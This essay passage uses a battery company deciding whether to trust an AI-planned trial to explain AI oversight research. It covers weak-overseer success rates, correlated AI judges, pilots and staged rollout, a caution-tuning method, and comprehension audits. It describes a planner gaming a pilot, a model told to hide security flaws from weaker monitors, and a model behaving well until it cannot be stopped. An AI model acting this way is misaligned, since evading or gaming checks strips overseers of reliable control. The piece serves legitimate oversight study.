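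For their four games, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they derive success rates of 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

These numbers depend heavily on the rules of each game, so they don't give the odds of catching a bad battery plan. The opponents were only following instructions to deceive, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like rather than ability. The derived rates also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The company could still use the method. If its reviewers miss 10 percent of planted flaws from a weak planner, 20 percent from a better one and 35 percent from the best available, it should not expect them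 to supervise the next planner adequately.

### Success below expert level and plans beyond it

A procedure can pass all these tests and still fail on plans that no expert can judge, where it is needed most. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written alignment research to become harder to check as models improve, partly because some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Nobody can score such work directly, so developers have to predict how well their methods will perform on it from results on easier work.

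The objection has less force in battery chemistry than in alignment research. An old trial can test the procedure even if no expert could have predicted its result, because the engineers measured how long the cells lasted. The company could build part of its test from additives that surprised all its chemists and see whether the procedure does better than they did. Some of those surprises will have been bad luck, so even an excellent procedure would miss many of them. Alignment researchers have no comparable record because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, nobody can safely put a dangerous system in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does.

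Another reply is to have each generation of models help check the next, so that the gap between overseer and model stays small. Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan for automated alignment research that rests on this hope. They worry that an undetected error at one stage produces false confidence in the next model, which then helps to assess its own successor. The calculation by Engels and colleagues suggests a further problem, because small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent.

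Cotra's own case for sandwiching was more modest. She argued that researchers should practise what they will eventually need to do, and that it is better to meet serious problems while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. She was very uncertain how much this would help with a model that behaves well only until it can no longer be stopped, but she thought milder versions of such behaviour would probably appear first and give researchers something to study. This seems a fair reason to run the tests, but not to trust a procedure because it passed them.

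A failed test is easier to interpret than a successful one. If a procedure cannot help non-experts find flaws that an expert would recognise, there is little reason to expect it to work on flaws that no expert would recognise. *Tampered ML* is a warning because the best models missed many of its flaws, even though the flaws were isolated and nobody was trying to hide them.

There is also little practical experience with these procedures outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. For now, the battery manager must rely mainly on her own test. If her reviewers' accuracy falls from 85 percent on familiar molecules to 70 percent on less familiar ones, she should assume it will be lower still for a molecule unlike any the company has tried.

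## Deciding whether to act, and acting in stages

By now the battery manager has a forecast, a list of unanswered objections, and a test record of how often her reviewers approve good and bad plans. She can approve the plan, reject it, ask for more evidence, or pay for a *pilot*, a smaller version of the plan that costs less and gives results sooner.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose the full two-year trial costs $100,000 and earns the company $300,000 if the additive works. The trial makes money on average only if the chance of success is above one third (100/300).

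The forecaster gives the plan a 20 percent chance of working, which is also the success rate of the company's latest trials. The reviewers, who haven't seen the forecast, then approve the plan. In the company's test, they approved 70 percent of good plans and 40 percent of bad ones. Out of 100 plans with a 20 percent forecast, they would approve 14 of the 20 that work and 32 of the 80 that don't. About 30 percent of the approved plans (14 of 46) would therefore work. At 30 percent, the trial loses $10,000 on average (0.3 × 300 − 100 = −10, in thousands of dollars).

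The 30 percent chance of success is uncertain. If the test contained 60 bad plans, the reviewers' true rate of approving bad plans could be from about 29 to 53 percent. The chance of success would then be between 25 and 38 percent, a range that includes the break-even point.

If the reviewers had already read an objection when they approved the plan, their verdict reflects it, and the manager should not lower her estimate of the plan's chance of success again because of it. But if the objection is about serious harm, a good chance of success is not enough reason to dismiss it. She might be 95 percent sure that the additive releases no gas in a hot car, but she should still insist on warming a few charged cells to check, because the test takes so little effort.

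| What the manager finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| A confirmed flaw defeats the plan, and no revision removes it | Reject |
| A cheap check could change her mind | Ask for more |
| The chance is too low or too uncertain, but a small version would separate good plans from bad | Run a pilot |
| The chance is clearly above break-even, and no objection about serious harm remains open | Approve |

Asking for more information can backfire. Participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them online. The manager can protect herself a little by writing down in advance which result would make her reject the plan.

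### Checks that share their mistakes

Suppose three AI reviewers approve the plan, and each approves 70 percent of good plans and 40 percent of bad ones, as above. If their errors were independent, all three would approve 34 percent of good plans and 6 percent of bad ones, and the chance of success would rise to 57 percent. If they always agreed, the second and third approvals would add no information, and the chance would stay at 30 percent. The manager would approve the plan at 57 percent but not at 30.

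Capable models seem to be closer to the second case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two replies was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

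Giving the same model a new prompt helps even less. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, used 21 judge configurations and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still did better than any single configuration.

Adding weaker models can help somewhat, because they make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3 percent. On a second, harder set of examples, the enlarged panel was the most accurate of all, at 71.3 percent. Cleverer ways of counting votes help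 less. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

The manager can avoid most of this by treating "all three approved" as a single piece of evidence and checking how often it happened for good and bad plans in her test. If all three approved 60 percent of the good plans and 30 percent of the bad ones, the chance of success is 12 in 36, so acting only just breaks even. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise recommends using a small set of trusted examples to measure the errors that judges share.

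The same caution applies to different kinds of check. A forecast, a list of objections and a debate may all come from one model that wrongly treats heat as a good substitute for aging. A measurement on a real cell is then more informative than a fourth check from that model.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose the company can spend $10,000 to age a few full-size cells for three months. This pilot passes 80 percent of the plans that would work and 20 percent of those that would not. For 100 plans, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the results would be as follows.

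| | Would work | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the pilot | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Fails the pilot | 6 | 56 | 62 |

If the plan passes, its chance of success rises to 24/38, or 63 percent, and the full trial is worth about $89,500 on average. If it fails, the chance drops to about 10 percent and the manager stops. Since the plan passes 38 percent of the time, running the pilot first is worth 0.38 × $89,500 − $10,000, or about $24,000 on average, whereas going straight to the full trial would lose $10,000. The company could pay up to about $34,000 for the pilot before it would do better to reject the plan outright.

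The gain comes entirely from the manager's freedom to stop. If the plan had started with a 90 percent chance of success, it would still have a 69 percent chance after failing the pilot, and she would go ahead. If it had started at 5 percent, passing would raise it only to 17 percent, and she would still reject it. Either way, the pilot would waste $10,000 because its result could not change her decision.

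### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the pilot's error rates stay the same, but a planner that knows how the pilot works can choose plans that do well in it. For example, an additive that protects cells for three months and then breaks down would pass every time. If the pilot passes a share f of the bad plans, it is worth 38 − 70f thousand dollars in this example. At 20 percent that is $24,000, but at 60 percent the company loses $4,000. As with measurements used in training, engineers should choose the test themselves, and here they should wait until the planner has submitted its plan.

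Some effects appear only at scale. If a fault affects one cell in 1,000, a pilot with 200 cells has an 82 percent chance of showing no faults, while a production run of 100,000 cells would contain about 100 faulty ones. Other faults depend on how the cells are used together. A cell that warms harmlessly on a laboratory bench may overheat when a hundred others surround it.

The risk of permanent harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose a plan that has passed the pilot still has a 2 percent chance of causing fires that cost the company $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the $89,500 the trial was worth. The manager also has no good way to tell whether the chance of fire is 2 percent or 0.2 percent. Averages are a poor guide to permanent harm anyway, because a company can make up for a failed trial with the next success, but it cannot undo a death.

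Acting in stages therefore makes sense, with a limit on the harm each stage can do. The company might start with cells in its laboratory, then put 2,000 in products it can recall, and only then sell 100,000. If none of the 2,000 fails, the manager can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 0.15 percent, which still allows up to 150 faulty cells in the full run. Each stage must also last long enough for the fault to appear. If gas builds up over six months, a three-month stage will miss it, however many cells it includes.

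### Setting the level of caution from experience

A company that makes many small decisions can learn from their results how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to do this for an AI agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions. One of the actions is always a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent rates how useful each action would be, and several weaker but trusted overseers score each action by their own criteria. The method then calculates

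penalty = sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of the default|

adjusted score = usefulness − λ × penalty

Here λ is the level of caution. The agent takes the action with the highest adjusted score and breaks ties in favor of the default. In the following example, three overseers score the safety of each action from 0 to 1.

| Action | Usefulness | Overseers' scores | Penalty | Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1.2 |
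|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 | 1.0 | **0.70** | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Pilot | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.52 | **0.32** | 0.12 |
| Keep the old electrolyte (default) | 0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

As λ rises, the choice moves from the full trial to the pilot and then to the default. The overseers do not have to agree on the best action, as long as they score a dangerous one differently from the default. Oddly, the formula also penalizes an action they consider safer than the default.

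Nobody has to guess the right value of λ. After each action, someone records the harm as a number from 0 to 1, and the method sets

new λ = λ + η × (harm − α)

where α is the rate of harm the company will accept and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful one.

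Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions

average harm ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ_start) / η + 1) / n

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the default always wins. In the example λ_safe is 1, provided that no other decision needs a higher value. If λ starts at 0, the limit on average harm is 9.3 percent after 100 actions and 5.4 percent after 1,000. After ten actions it is 48 percent, which is little comfort to a manager who approves ten plans a year. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen, because repeated harm eventually raises λ enough to force the default.

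The proof assumes that the default never does harm and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. The guarantee still holds with poor overseers, but the method becomes overly cautious. If a harmful action is 0.7 more useful than the default and its penalty is only 0.1, λ must reach 7 to stop it, which is high enough to block the pilot too.

The basic guarantee also requires the company to see the harm immediately. Overman and Bayati extend it to delayed results by adding the longest delay, counted in decisions, to the top of the fraction. If the company makes one decision a week and waits 650 days for results, that adds 93. The limit is still above 100 percent after 100 decisions and about 15 percent after 1,000, which would take 19 years. The method would better suit decisions with quick results, such as which molecule to mix next, where an engineer can see a leak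 the same day.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three repairs for each, and the one that took the least work was the default. In about half the cases, the researchers told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in its most thorough repair. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read each repair alongside four randomly chosen files and then scored it.

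| Rule | Repairs accepted with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of hidden flaws stayed close to the targets or below them, but the overseers' scores added little to the number of problems solved. A company that ignored the overseers, picked the thorough repair at random in 9 percent of cases and used the default in the rest would also accept hidden flaws 5 percent of the time, and it would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. Using the scores raised that share by less than one percentage point, or two or three problems out of 300.

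The method's ability to adapt is more useful. In another test, the share of repairs with a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through. While the share was high, the method accepted flawed repairs 6.1 percent of the time against a target of 5 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. In one game, an unrestricted agent committed violations in 30 percent of its moves. With a 10 percent target, the rate fell to 8.2 percent and the agent kept about three quarters of its reward.

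In all these experiments, the method received feedback after every step on whether it had allowed harm, which a manager often would not have. The method also becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. A 5 percent target would be unacceptable for fires in customers' homes, for example.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

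A manager can approve each stage of a project and still lose track of what her company is doing, especially if AI systems produce more work than anyone reads. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research at leading AI companies, and that work on it stop if those people cannot explain it.

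The auditors spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then follow its projects. They audit some projects because they are important or show warning signs, such as rapidly growing code with few comments from reviewers, and choose others at random. The team gets too little notice to study for the audit. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, team members explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one person must be able to answer adequately about each important aspect of the project. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

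The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company pauses that work and every release that depends on it until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Managers may not punish individuals for a poor result, because fear would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

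The proposal gives an invented example of what an audit might catch. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens to experiments that stop early, and the team leader replies that the system leaves them out. But the code fills in their missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished experiment could be selected as the best. The team fails the audit, even though a colleague had reviewed every change to the code.

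In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result and reports only the second run. He can't say what caused the first result or justify excluding it, but the auditors pass him because he understands what he did and can reason about the mistake. The rule keeps the audit focused on comprehension, but a team that fully understands a bad plan can still pass.

A few audits are enough to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of projects would fail, nine random audits have at least a 90 percent chance of finding one. If only 5 percent would fail, reaching that chance takes 45 audits.

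The evidence so far is more about the problem than the remedy. The proposal includes a study of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183 percent. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing comments per line at 36 percent of the early 2024 rate on code with detectable AI involvement, and at 46 percent of that rate on other code. This suggests that people read less carefully, but longer or more repetitive code could also reduce comments per line. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that had no detectable AI involvement and came from contributors who did not submit very large volumes of code.

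Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over three months. This would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. If the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work, the pilot could not show whether there were none or the audits were too weak to find them.

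Auditors who depend on a company for income may hesitate to fail it, so the proposal favors mandatory audits in which the company does not choose its auditor. Competition could also lead companies to relax the standard over time. According to the proposal, people still need to understand what they approve, despite the objection that AI reviewers could do the checking instead, because nobody has shown that AI review is adequate on its own.

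The battery company could run a shorter version of this audit. Its outside electrochemist could spend an hour asking the team why six weeks of heat can stand in for two years of use, what would make the pilot misleading, and why the plan has no storage test. If the team can answer only that the model recommended it, the manager has a reason to wait until someone understands the plan. But if the plan rests on chemistry that no expert can follow, the team will keep failing the audit, and the company will have to either give up the plan or drop the rule that the team must pass.
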